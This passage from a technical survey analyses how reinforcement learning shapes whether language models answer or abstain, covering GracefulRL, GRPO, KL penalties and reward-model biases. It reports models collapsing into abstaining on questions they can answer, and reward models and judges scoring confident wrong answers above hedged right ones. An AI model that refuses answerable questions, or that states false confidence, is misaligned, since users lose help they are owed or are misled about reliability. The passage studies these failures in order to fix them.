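Arora and colleagues take a different approach, called GracefulRL. Instead of the expected reward, it maximizes

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log P(no error),

where "no error" includes both correct answers and abstentions. A larger c makes the model more cautious.

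The logarithm keeps the gradient from vanishing when answers become rare. The probability of success is hq, and its slope with respect to the log-odds of answering is h(1 − h)q. Taking the logarithm divides this slope by hq, leaving 1 − h. At h = 0.0001, the success term gives a push of almost 1 − c toward answering. The push from the term that discourages errors fades to zero as answers become rare.

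This changes what the model should do as well as how fast it learns. On a single question with a fixed q, the best policy under this objective is still to answer every time if q is above c. If q is below c, the best policy is to answer a share (1 − c)/(1 − q) of the time rather than never. With c = 0.8 and q = 0.3, for example, the model should answer 29% of the time, whereas maximizing expected reward would mean always abstaining. The objective leaves some guessing on hard questions so that the model keeps learning.

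In practice, the algorithm must estimate these probabilities from a group of responses. It splits a credit of 1 − c equally among the correct answers and a credit of c equally among all responses that aren't wrong, then subtracts the group's mean. If only one answer is correct, it therefore gets the whole 1 − c, no matter how many other responses abstain.

In a group with just one answer, this gives the answer an advantage of (1 − c)(G − 1)/G if it is right and −c/G if it is wrong. The effective penalty in these groups is λ/(G − 1), compared with 1 under GRPO and λ under mean-centering. At λ = 4, groups of 16 encourage rare answers when q is above 0.21, and groups of 64 do so when q is above 0.06. (The algorithm can also add a small constant to the denominators, which raises these figures.)

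The group still has to contain a success for the model to learn from it. In the maze with c = 0.8, GracefulRL also collapsed with groups of 16 and 32, while runs with groups of 64 still had some success. Arora and colleagues' proof that the gradient doesn't vanish applies to the exact expected gradient, so it doesn't rule out this kind of failure.

### Results on math problems and Minesweeper

Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on math problems at five values of c, from 0 to 0.8. The prompt included an instruction on how cautious to be, which for c = 0.8 was "Be quite careful and avoid guessing."

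On AIME competition problems, raising c from 0 to 0.8 lowered the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. Most of the abstentions therefore replaced wrong answers. The method also got more problems right at a given error rate than RLCR with a confidence cutoff.

The cautious model still answered too often for its penalty. Its success rate was at most 17.8%, so no more than two-thirds of its answers were right, while c = 0.8 requires 80%. At the equivalent λ = 4, its average reward was at best −0.18, compared with 0 for always abstaining. The c = 0 setting would have scored about −3 at the same penalty. The cautious model may have answered too often because the objective allows some guessing, but AIME problems may also be harder than the training problems.

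RLOO did much worse than GracefulRL in a direct comparison using the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base. At c = 0.4, RLOO ended up abstaining on every training problem. GracefulRL finished by getting 21% right, abstaining on 58% and getting the rest wrong, so about half of the answers it gave were correct.

The method also worked in Minesweeper, where a model uncovers squares on a board while avoiding hidden mines. Clearing the board counts as success, hitting a mine as an error, and running out of turns without hitting a mine as a fallback. Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for 250 steps and tested it on 500 new boards.

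| Method | c | Equivalent λ | Cleared the board | Hit a mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only (MaxRL) | 0 | 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 0.33 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 1 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 3 | 73.6% | 5.6% |
| RLOO | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At c = 0.5, the model made fewer errors and cleared more boards. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid mines kept it in positions from which it could still win. The model trained only for success made most of its errors late in the game, when a risky move was often its only chance. Caution may help less on single questions, where abstaining ends the attempt.

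Mean-centered rewards don't always lead to collapse. RLEC uses them too, and its models learned to abstain selectively at targets as high as 0.9. Its training mixed high and low targets, and the low ones gave the models a steady incentive to answer.

### Adjusting the reward as the model improves

In the maze, RLOO worked best when the safe reward was close to the network's success rate, so Arora and colleagues also tried adjusting the reward during training by setting c to a fixed fraction of the current success rate. This kept the math models from always abstaining, but they ended up almost always answering.

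The 1.7-billion-parameter model's abstention rate fell below 0.5% by about step 260 and stayed there. The 4-billion-parameter model at first seemed to be succeeding, abstaining on about 30% of training problems, but its rate also dropped below 0.5% around step 850. By the end, about 57% of its responses were wrong.

The formula makes it likely that a run ends in always guessing. The success rate counts abstentions as failures, so it is never higher than the model's accuracy on the questions it answers. If the reward for abstaining is set below the success rate, abstaining on the average question therefore earns less than answering. If updates also shift the model's behavior on all questions together, it learns to answer everything, and saturation then makes abstentions too rare for training to restore them.

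A short run could have missed this collapse. The overall reward can also be misleading when a model collapses into abstaining, because the reward rises toward zero as the model stops giving answers that lose points on average. A drop in coverage on questions the model can still answer is a much better warning sign.

### Why discarding uniform groups doesn't help

In a collapsed model, the responses in most groups all get the same reward. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples new ones until it has a full batch of groups with differing rewards. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the expected update from the reward per sampled response.

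Leaving out uniform groups makes the average update larger without changing its direction, but the algorithm must sample more groups by the same factor. Suppose the model answers one time in 1,000. About 99.2% of groups of eight then contain only abstentions, so the algorithm needs roughly 125 groups to find one with an answer. Without the filter, the same 125 groups would still contain one useful group on average and move the model by the same amount.

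The filter therefore makes learning look faster when a developer plots it against the number of updates, but the model still needs the same total number of samples. It collapses into always abstaining in fewer updates if the average push favors abstaining, and recovers in fewer updates if the push favors answering.

Che and colleagues confirmed this by calculating the expected updates exactly, and the two methods matched to six significant figures. They couldn't compare full training curves on their real questions, because the filter used up its sampling budget from the first step. Practical systems also limit how many times they resample, so training can stall once almost every group is uniform.

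## The penalty for moving away from the starting model

Many training runs subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the model keeps its fluency and other skills while its reward rises. The penalty also preserves some of the starting model's tendency to answer or abstain. If the penalty's weight, β, is large, a model that guessed or abstained too often before training will continue to do so. If β is small, the reward largely determines the outcome, and the penalty is too weak to make a model that has stopped answering start again.

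The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(π‖π₀), where π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. The divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over responses y sampled from π. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as they move apart.

### How β changes the answer rate

With this penalty, training maximizes the average reward minus β · KL(π‖π₀). The best possible policy is

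π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. For any policy π, the quantity to maximize equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*), and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π*. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory.

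Now suppose training can change how often the model answers a question but not which answers it gives. This is a reasonable approximation for an obscure fact, because practice on other questions won't teach it. If the starting model answers with probability h₀, and answering earns m = q − λ(1 − q) on average, training maximizes

h·m − β[h log(h/h₀) + (1 − h) log((1 − h)/(1 − h₀))].

Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives

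log(h/(1 − h)) = log(h₀/(1 − h₀)) + m/β.

The log-odds of answering are their starting value plus the average reward for answering divided by β.

Suppose a model starts out answering 98% of the time on a question with q = 0.4 at λ = 1. Answering loses 0.2 points on average, so the model should abstain. At β = 0.1, the reward lowers its log-odds of answering by 2, from 3.89 to 1.89, so it still answers 87% of the time. The table also shows the opposite case, where a model starts out answering 2% of the time on a question it should answer.

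| β | Starts at 98%, q = 0.4 | Starts at 2%, q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 47% | 53% |
| 0.01 | Almost never | Almost always |

The penalty in effect moves the answering threshold. The model answers more than half the time when q is above

[λ − β log(h₀/(1 − h₀))]/(1 + λ).

At λ = 1 and β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.31 for the model that starts at 98% and 0.69 for the one that starts at 2%, instead of 0.5 for both. A larger λ makes the shift smaller. At λ = 9, the first model's threshold is 0.86 instead of 0.90. The optimum depends only on the ratio of the rewards to β, so multiplying every reward by 0.1 has the same effect as multiplying β by ten.

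If training can also change the answers, the best policy instead answers nearly every question correctly. The starting model already gives the right answer 40% of the time, and at β = 0.1 the factor exp(r/β) makes right answers far more likely than wrong ones or abstentions. A model can approach this policy on training questions by memorizing the answers, but that doesn't help with new questions.

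The formula also multiplies the probabilities of all responses with the same reward by the same factor. Under right-or-wrong grading, abstentions and wrong answers get the same reward, so their ratio stays at its starting value. If a model starts with 30% right answers, 50% wrong answers and 20% abstentions, and the optimum has 90% right answers, the remaining 10% splits into about 7% wrong answers and 3% abstentions.

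### Dividing only the reward by σ

GRPO divides the reward part of the update by the standard deviation σ of the rewards, but doesn't divide the penalty. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that, for large groups, this is equivalent to leaving the reward undivided and changing the penalty's weight from β to βσ. Since σ depends on the question, so does the effective penalty.

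At λ = 1, a model that answers 98% of the time has σ = 0.97 on a question with q = 0.4 and σ = 0.31 on one with q = 0.98. Relative to the reward, the same β therefore penalizes moving away from the starting model about three times as strongly on the first question. σ can exceed 1 when λ is large. At λ = 9 and q = 0.4, σ is 4.9, so the effective penalty is almost five times β.

The effective penalty also changes during training. As the model abstains more on a question, its rewards vary less, σ shrinks and the penalty weakens, so the model can abstain still more. In the example that started at 98%, the division lowers the final answer rate at β = 0.1 only from 87% to 84%. At β = 0.05, however, the rate never settles near 47%. Instead it keeps falling until the model almost never answers. (Both figures assume large groups and the exact KL gradient.)

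Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the same dependence for right-or-wrong rewards. Each round of the algorithm sets the log-odds of success to their value under the starting model plus 1/(βσ), where σ is calculated from the previous round's success rate and a small constant keeps it away from zero. σ is 0.5 at a success rate of 50% and 0.14 at 98%, so the penalty is weakest on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Mroueh also shows that, under mild assumptions, the success rate settles above its starting value.

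### Why the penalty can't restart a silent model

The optimum describes where training would end, not how fast it gets there. Che and colleagues calculated the force that the KL penalty exerts along the way. For a yes-or-no choice to answer, the expected push on the log-odds v is

h(1 − h) · [m − β(v − v₀)],

where v₀ is the starting value. The penalty's pull carries the same factor h(1 − h) as the reward gradient, so saturation weakens both together. For a model that started at 98%, with β = 0.05, the pull back toward answering is 0.049 when the model answers half the time. At an answer rate of 1 in 10,000 it is about 0.00007, although the model is now much farther from where it started.

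The total penalty for never answering is also limited. It is β · log(1/(1 − h₀)), or 3.9β for the model that started at 98%. At β = 0.05 this is 0.196 points, the same as the starting model's average loss on the question with q = 0.4. When β is lower, never answering scores better than staying at the starting model, even after the penalty.

Che and colleagues calculated this limit for a hypothetical model based on public leaderboard results. The limit was β = 0.139 if the model starts by answering 80% of questions and 0.041 if it starts by answering 99.9%. They put typical values of β between 0.001 and 0.05, so most are too small to make silence worse than the starting model.

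The shared factor scales the effects of the reward and the penalty equally, so it slows training without changing the point where they balance. If each question had its own parameter for the answer rate, that parameter would settle at v₀ + m/β, and the resulting policy would approach Chow's rule as β shrinks.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a similar conclusion for a single prompt considered alone. They study training with unreliable graders and find that any β above zero leads to one stable mixture of good and bad responses. In their equation, though, the penalty's effect fades more slowly than the reward's when nearly all responses are good or nearly all are bad. With the ordinary gradient that Che and colleagues use, both effects fade at the same rate, so the final mixture can be far more extreme. Rad and colleagues set β to zero in their training runs, so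 those runs don't test their prediction about the mixture.

### What makes the whole model collapse

In the models that Che and colleagues analyze, collapse requires three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents it:

1. Answering every question loses points on average.
2. The model chooses between answering and abstaining during training, so that an abstention ends the attempt.
3. The questions share the parameters that set the answer rate, and the model's internal signal of confidence has a limited range.

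Under the third condition, training on hard questions can stop the model from answering easy ones. Che and colleagues write the log-odds of answering as c₀ + c₁φ, where φ is a confidence signal between 0 and 1. Losses on hard questions lower c₀, which makes the model less likely to answer any question. Training can separate easy from hard questions by changing c₁, but their log-odds can never differ by more than the size of c₁. During the collapse, c₁ grows only with the logarithm of training time, so recovery can take extremely long.

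In simulations with λ = 4.5 and β = 0.001, the model had a weak, medium or strong confidence signal. The best policy would have answered 3.5%, 26% or 47% of the questions, respectively. After training with the usual KL penalty, the model was more likely to abstain than to answer on every question, whichever signal it had.

A penalty on the squared change in the model's parameters did better than the KL penalty, because its pull doesn't contain the fading factor. It raised coverage to 23% with the medium signal and 47% with the strong one, both close to the best value, but left it at zero with the weak signal. Analyses that replace the KL penalty with this simpler one can therefore make training look safer than it is.

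The strength of the KL penalty hardly mattered in these simulations. In a run at β = 0.001, the penalty never offset more than 0.8% of the reward's push. Reducing β to 0.0001 changed the time at which the average reward rose back to zero by about 3%.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a model can't represent the KL-regularized optimum, a small β can drive it away from the starting model's variety and toward a few rewarded responses that it can easily produce. The paper doesn't study abstention, but "I don't know" is a very easy response to produce. The paper's argument is another reason not to treat the formula for π* as a forecast of how the trained model will behave.

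The KL penalty can even push a model toward abstaining. When computed over full responses, the penalty covers changes in the answers themselves as well as in the answer rate, and the part for changed answers applies only when the model answers. Suppose training has moved the answers by a KL of 5, while "I don't know" has stayed the same. At β = 0.05, the penalty then subtracts an extra 0.25 points per answer on average, which raises the threshold for answering at λ = 1 from 0.5 to 0.625. This effect was tiny in Che and colleagues' simulations, but long reasoning has many more tokens in which the answers can drift.

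### The full-model runs

The collapse of Qwen2.5-1.5B described earlier happened with a KL penalty in place. Che and colleagues included the penalty in the reward, with its own leave-one-out baseline, so its gradient was correct on average. They used a threshold of 0.818, equivalent to λ = 4.5. About 80% of the training questions had success rates between 15% and 35%, and the rest had rates of at least 90%.

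The median answer rate on the 500 held-out easy questions, already below 1% after ten updates, was at most 0.00002 by update 8,000.

Average forced-answer accuracy stayed high, but the model could still have forgotten the answers to some questions. To check, Che and colleagues made the model answer each question 256 times at several points in training. In each run, the lower 95% confidence bound on accuracy stayed above the threshold at every check for between 432 and 461 of the 500 questions. The answer rate collapsed on these questions too.

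The control runs kept the KL penalty on the hard questions and removed only the reward signal from those questions. These runs did not collapse, so the penalty did not cause the collapse.

The gradients at the end of training match the theory. On a fixed set of test prompts, the collapsed models had a reward gradient of 0, and the gradient of the KL penalty on the answer rate was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The control model's reward gradient at the same step was 108. A collapsed model samples only abstentions, so it gets no reward signal, and the KL penalty's gradient is too small to move it back toward its starting behavior.

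The 7-billion-parameter model answered less often at the start, attempting only about half of the questions it could answer when offered the option to abstain. It still collapsed, while the control's median answer rate rose from 0.56 to 0.93 within ten updates. The collapsed model later recovered only partly, to a mean answer rate of 0.65, so it still abstained on many easy questions. This was a single run, and the timing of the recovery could be very different in another.

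These experiments show that the collapse can happen with a KL penalty in place, but not how common it is. Both models are from the Qwen2.5 family, and all the questions have short factual answers. Che and colleagues also built the training mixtures so that answering everything would lose points.

The choice to abstain was also unusually simple. The model had to begin with one of two tokens, and the token for abstaining ended the response immediately. A model that reasons first and can decline in many ways might behave differently. The proof for full responses also assumes that answers and refusals use separate parameters, which isn't true of an ordinary language model.

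### The direction of the KL

Swapping the two models in the KL gives a different penalty. KL(π₀‖π) averages log(π₀(y | x)/π(y | x)) over responses from the starting model. If the starting model often answers and the trained model never does, this penalty is infinite. (The names are confusing: Che and colleagues call this swapped version the reverse KL, while Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, use "reverse KL" for the usual version.)

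When the model chooses only whether to answer, the pull of the swapped KL is β(h₀ − h), without the factor h(1 − h) found in the usual KL's pull. The swapped KL's pull approaches βh₀ as answers become rare. For the model that started at 98%, with β = 0.05, the pull at an answer rate of 1 in 10,000 is 0.049, about 750 times that of the usual KL.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) solves a choice between two outcomes under both penalties. Applying its solution to the example with q = 0.4 and λ = 1 gives these answer rates:

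| β | Usual KL | Swapped KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | 48% |
| 0.05 | 47% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 0.00001% | 4.9% |
| 0.001 | Practically 0 | 0.5% |

At β = 0.1, the swapped KL preserves less of the starting model's habit than the usual KL does. At β = 0.01, it keeps the model answering often enough to continue learning from its answers, but the model still guesses on about 5% of attempts at a question where it should always abstain. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) separates the objective with this penalty into a reinforcement-learning term and an imitation term, which trains the model to copy the starting model's responses, including its guesses.

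### The penalty GRPO actually applies

GRPO was designed to use the usual KL, but its standard implementation follows the gradient of the swapped one. The algorithm estimates the KL from each sampled response with the formula

π₀/π − 1 − log(π₀/π),

often called K3. Its average over the current model's responses is the usual KL. But GRPO puts this estimate in the loss and differentiates it with the sampled responses held fixed, which ignores how a change in the model would change what it samples. Vojnovic and Yun show that the resulting gradient is that of KL(π₀‖π). Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, warn that differentiating KL estimates in this way usually gives the wrong gradient.

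This could help abstention, because the swapped KL's pull toward the starting model doesn't fade on average. Che and colleagues' runs used the correct gradient of the usual KL, so they don't directly show what GRPO's own penalty would do.

The penalty would pull the model back toward answering in rare, large updates. If a model that started out answering 98% of the time now answers once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight contains an answer. In that group, the penalty multiplies the push toward the answer by π₀/π, or about 9,800. The other groups provide no pull toward answering. At the answer rates below 1 in 50,000 that the smaller models reached, a run could go a very long time without such an update. Many training systems also limit the size of the gradient, which would remove most of the push from these rare updates.

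*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports severe instability and gradient spikes when K3 is in the loss. Diffusion models generate text differently from most language models, but the ratio π₀/π can cause the same kind of spike in both. A developer could avoid the sampling problem by calculating the swapped KL on responses sampled from the starting model, which still answers often.

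Shah and colleagues compared K3 with K1, which is log(π/π₀), in two positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems, with five responses per prompt and a leave-one-out baseline.

| Estimate | Position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Usual KL | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Biased | Broke down |
| K3 | Loss | Biased, toward the swapped KL | Stable |

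With K1 in the loss, β has no effect on average. A developer could set a large β and still have nothing holding the model near its starting answer rate. Putting K1 in the reward, the combination with the correct gradient, also gave better accuracy on math and on science questions outside the training material.

*What Broke & Why* reports that nearly every GRPO implementation puts K3 in the loss, and recommends putting the KL penalty in the reward with K1 instead. Shah and colleagues' results support that advice for accuracy. For abstention there is a trade-off: K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, but its pull toward the starting model fades as the model stops giving answers. Shah and colleagues didn't train models to abstain, so it is unclear which version works better with a three-way reward.

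### Penalties in current use

Current training methods often use a small β or none. DAPO removes the KL penalty, and Rad and colleagues also trained without one. In early 2025, the default in the TRL library was β = 0.04. Vojnovic and Yun calculate that with a penalty this small, the reward mostly determines the model's behavior. For a question the model always gets wrong, their formula for large groups gives an abstention rate of at least 99.8%, provided the starting model sometimes abstains.

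Raising β enough to prevent collapse would create the opposite problem, because the model would keep answering most of the hard questions. Suppose the hard questions in Che and colleagues' mixture have q = 0.25 and the easy ones q = 0.95. At λ = 4.5, answering everything loses an average of about 2.4 points per question. If all questions shared one answer rate that started at 98%, keeping that rate above 50% would require a β of about 0.6, more than ten times the top of the typical range.

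Che and colleagues therefore keep the penalty unchanged and remove abstention from training. Their model answers every question and reports its confidence, and they apply a confidence cutoff after training to determine which answers to withhold.

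## Reward models trained on human preferences

A reward model learns its score for "I don't know" from people's choices rather than from a value set by a developer, and that score can be lower than the score for a wrong answer. In tests, most reward models score confident wording above hedged wording, even when the answer is wrong. Baselines and normalization, which turn these scores into advantages, usually change the size of the gap between two responses without changing which one scores higher.

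### How choices become scores

A reward model gives every response y to a prompt x a number R(x, y). Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If d = R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂), the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is

1/(1 + e^(−d)).

Training adjusts R to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The reward difference d is the log-odds that a rater prefers y₁, so if raters prefer y₁ 90% of the time, the best-fitting d is log 9, or about 2.2.

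The formula uses only the differences in score between responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the fit unchanged. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Bias Substitution* that comparisons identify the reward only up to a shift for each prompt. A score of 0.2 therefore means nothing by itself and can't safely be compared with a score on another prompt.

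The conversion formula λ = (A − W)/(C − A) also uses only differences, so raters' choices imply a penalty. Suppose raters prefer a right answer to "I don't know" 90% of the time. When they compare a wrong answer with "I don't know", they choose the wrong answer 90% of the time if they miss the error and 10% of the time if they notice it. If they miss half of all errors, they choose wrong answers and abstentions equally often, so both get the same score and λ = 0, as in right-or-wrong grading. If they miss more than half, λ is negative.

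This assumes the reward model can tell right answers from wrong ones. If it can't, it gives both the same score, and training favors either answering or abstaining, regardless of q.

### Scores for stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models prefer responses that state high confidence. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark that labels one response in each pair as better. They then added a line to each response stating a random confidence score, either low (0 to 3 out of 10) or high (7 to 10).

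Given two copies of the same response, the reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, for both better and worse responses. Attaching low confidence to the better response and high confidence to the worse one made the models pick the worse response much more often.

High confidence is appropriate for a good answer, so the result for the better responses isn't a fault. The result for the worse responses is more troubling, although a correct response can lose a comparison because of its style.

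### Scores for hedged answers

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test on questions with known answers. It compares a direct answer with the same answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think." A good reward model should prefer the direct version of a right answer and the hedged version of a wrong one. It should also score a hedged right answer above a direct wrong one.

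The five reward models tested included Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The table shows how often each model made the desired choice on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, before and after a correction described below.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong over direct wrong: before | After | Hedged right over direct wrong: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 37.6% | 48.9% | 46.0% | 50.5% |
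| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% | 82.9% | 30.9% | 78.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% | 69.7% | 55.6% | 79.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% | 80.4% | 56.8% | 81.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% | 47.1% | 46.3% | 73.0% |

Before the correction, three of the five models scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged right one more often than not. Across all four question sets, hedging the right answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The one exception to the general pattern was on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, where AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the direct version 63% of the time.

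The penalty for hedging also depended little on whether the reward models ranked the right answer first. On MMLU questions where the three Skywork models ranked a wrong answer first, they still scored the direct version of the right answer higher than the hedged version at least 95% of the time.

To make the correction, Fein and colleagues averaged the difference between a reward model's internal activations on hedged and direct versions of the same answers. They then removed the direction of this average difference from the activations before the model computed its score. Afterward, the Skywork models preferred the direct version 63% to 70% of the time on MMLU questions they ranked correctly, but 34% to 50% of the time on questions they got wrong. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

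These tests used hedged answers, which still contain information the reader can use. Fein and colleagues didn't test an outright "I don't know", which contains less and so may well score even lower.

### AI judges and human raters

A language model that serves as a judge can have the same bias, even when it is given the correct answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave five judges a question, a reference answer and a response to mark. When expressions of uncertainty were added to correct responses from GPT-4, the share marked correct fell from 92.7% to 73.7% with GPT-4o as the judge, and from 95.0% to 47.8% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With GPT-4-turbo, it rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%. All five judges are now old models, and the larger Llama model was much less affected than the smaller one.

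When a reward model trained on human preferences acts as the verifier, a correct answer that hedges may receive no credit. That would give the model being trained an incentive to drop hedges, even if the developer meant the reward to depend only on correctness.

Human judges in the same study marked 87.3% of plain responses and 87.0% of hedged ones accurately. However, they also had the reference answer, so they only needed to check whether each response matched it. Raters who compare chatbot responses often don't have one and may take confidence as a sign of quality. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier research for the claim that people tend to rate confident-sounding responses higher whether or not they are correct.

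### Does the bias reach the trained model?

GPT-4 is the best-known early example of a model that lost calibration in post-training. Leng and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on it as part of the evidence that training from human feedback makes models overconfident, possibly because it concentrates their output probabilities on fewer responses. Their own study measured the confidence that models state in words. On a set of common-sense questions, two models trained on preferences gave mostly high confidence scores, while their earlier versions without that training gave a wider range.

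They then trained Llama3-8B themselves with several variants of PPO. The table shows results on the same common-sense questions when the model answered without reasoning first. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last column is the chance that a random right answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means that stated confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

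| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| Plain PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

Leng and colleagues conclude that plain PPO harms calibration, but in this setting calibration error fell on four of the six question sets. A model that is always very confident gets a lower calibration error just by being right more often.

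The third row is a better test of the reward model's bias, because a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score and the ordinary reward model scored the responses. On grade-school math, this version was right 10.46% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.8954. The two numbers add to exactly 1, as they would if the model stated full confidence on every question.

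Leng and colleagues propose two fixes, PPO-M and PPO-C. PPO-M first trains the reward model further on responses with confidence scores attached, so that it gives higher rewards for high confidence on responses that raters chose and for low confidence on those they rejected.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence s, on a scale from 0 to 1, before scoring the response, and then combines the score R with a running average a of earlier scores. With their settings, the reward simplifies to

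a + 2s(R − a).

The stated confidence, s, scales the distance between the reward and the running average. At s = 0 the response receives the running average regardless of its quality, and at s = 1 its distance from the average doubles. Because the reward is linear in s, the model does best by stating either full confidence or none.

The running average also mixes scores from different prompts, and the Bradley-Terry fit doesn't make those scores comparable. If all responses to a prompt happen to score high, PPO-C rewards high confidence on all of them, including the wrong ones.

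Both fixes greatly reduced the calibration error, but neither made confidence a better guide to which answers were right than it had been before training. They mainly lowered confidence overall. The last column, which barely changed, matters more to a developer who wants to withhold answers below a confidence cutoff.

Lamparth and colleagues found that training with a biased reward model doesn't always make a language model overconfident. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps of GRPO with Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that strongly penalized hedges in the earlier test. The trained model's stated confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

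A likely reason is that training can change confidence only if responses to the same prompt differ in how confident they sound. General chat prompts may rarely produce such differences, whereas Leng and colleagues' confidence prompts regularly did.

When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty of 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, the model became overconfident. Its accuracy also fell on TriviaQA, though not on MMLU. A ten-token hedge loses 0.4 or 0.8 points under these penalties, which may partly explain the overconfidence. A bare "I don't know" would lose far fewer points than a long answer, but they measured stated confidence, not abstention.

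Evidence on outright abstention comes from finished models. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 frontier models the penalty for a wrong answer and let them abstain on math, medical and science questions. Abstention stayed close to zero as the penalty, λ, rose from 1 to 100. The researchers suggest that preference training can score abstention as unhelpful. But these models were also trained with verifiers, so it is unclear from this result which kind of training is responsible.

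### From scores to advantages

Suppose a reward model scores a confident wrong answer at 1.2, a hedged version of it at 0.9, an abstention at 0.2 and a right answer at 2.0. The implied λ is (0.2 − 1.2)/(2.0 − 0.2), or about −0.56, so guessing scores higher than abstaining even when the guess is certain to be wrong. To get λ = 1, the abstention would have to score 1.6.

The table shows the original scores after common processing steps, each applied separately. It assumes a reference response that scores 1.0, a batch with a mean score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, and a value function that predicts 0.7. For the last row, the three responses form the whole group.

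| Step | Confident wrong | Hedge | Abstention | Gap between wrong and abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Subtract the reference response's score | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.8 | 1.0 |
| Whiten over the batch | 0.35 | 0.2 | −0.15 | 0.5 |
| Clip to between −1 and 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Subtract the value function's prediction | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Subtract the group mean, divide by its standard deviation | 1.03 | 0.32 | −1.35 | 2.4 |

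The abstention ranks last in every row. To make it rank first, a developer has to change the reward model's scores or the data the model was trained on.

Some pipelines score a fixed reference response to each prompt and subtract that score from the scores of other responses to the prompt. This preserves the order of those responses and the gaps between their scores, but removes the arbitrary shift for each prompt, which helps if a later step compares scores across prompts.

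**Whitening.** This means subtracting the mean of a whole batch and dividing by its standard deviation. It keeps the order within a prompt and multiplies every gap by the same factor. The size of the gap still matters when there is a KL penalty. At β = 0.1, the KL-regularized optimum makes the abstention about 22,000 times rarer relative to the confident wrong answer if the gap is 1.0, but only about 150 times rarer if the gap is 0.5. (If the pipeline whitens advantages that already include the KL penalty, it rescales both and the balance stays the same.)

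The order of whitening and subtracting each prompt's average also affects the result. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 3 between prompts and 0.4 within a prompt. Whitening the raw scores shrinks a gap of 1.0 between two responses to the same prompt to 0.33, while subtracting each prompt's average before whitening enlarges it to 2.5. The variation between prompts may be largely arbitrary, so it's a poor basis for deciding how strongly to discourage abstaining.

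Clipping can't reverse the order of two individual scores, but it can make them equal. If the reward model scored every response to this prompt one point higher, all three would exceed the upper limit and be clipped to the same score. Clipping can also reverse which choice is better on average. Suppose a right answer scores 3.5, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0.2. At q = 0.3, guessing scores 0.35 on average. After clipping to the range from −1 to 1, it scores −0.4, so abstaining becomes the better choice.

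A learned value function that predicts reward from the prompt alone is an ordinary baseline, so it leaves the gaps between responses unchanged. PPO often also replaces part of the final reward with predictions made later in the response. If the value function wrongly predicts 0.9 once a response has begun "I don't know," those opening words can get an advantage of +0.2 instead of −0.5. An inaccurate value function can therefore reverse the order of responses until it learns that abstentions score 0.2.

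### How a small spread magnifies noise

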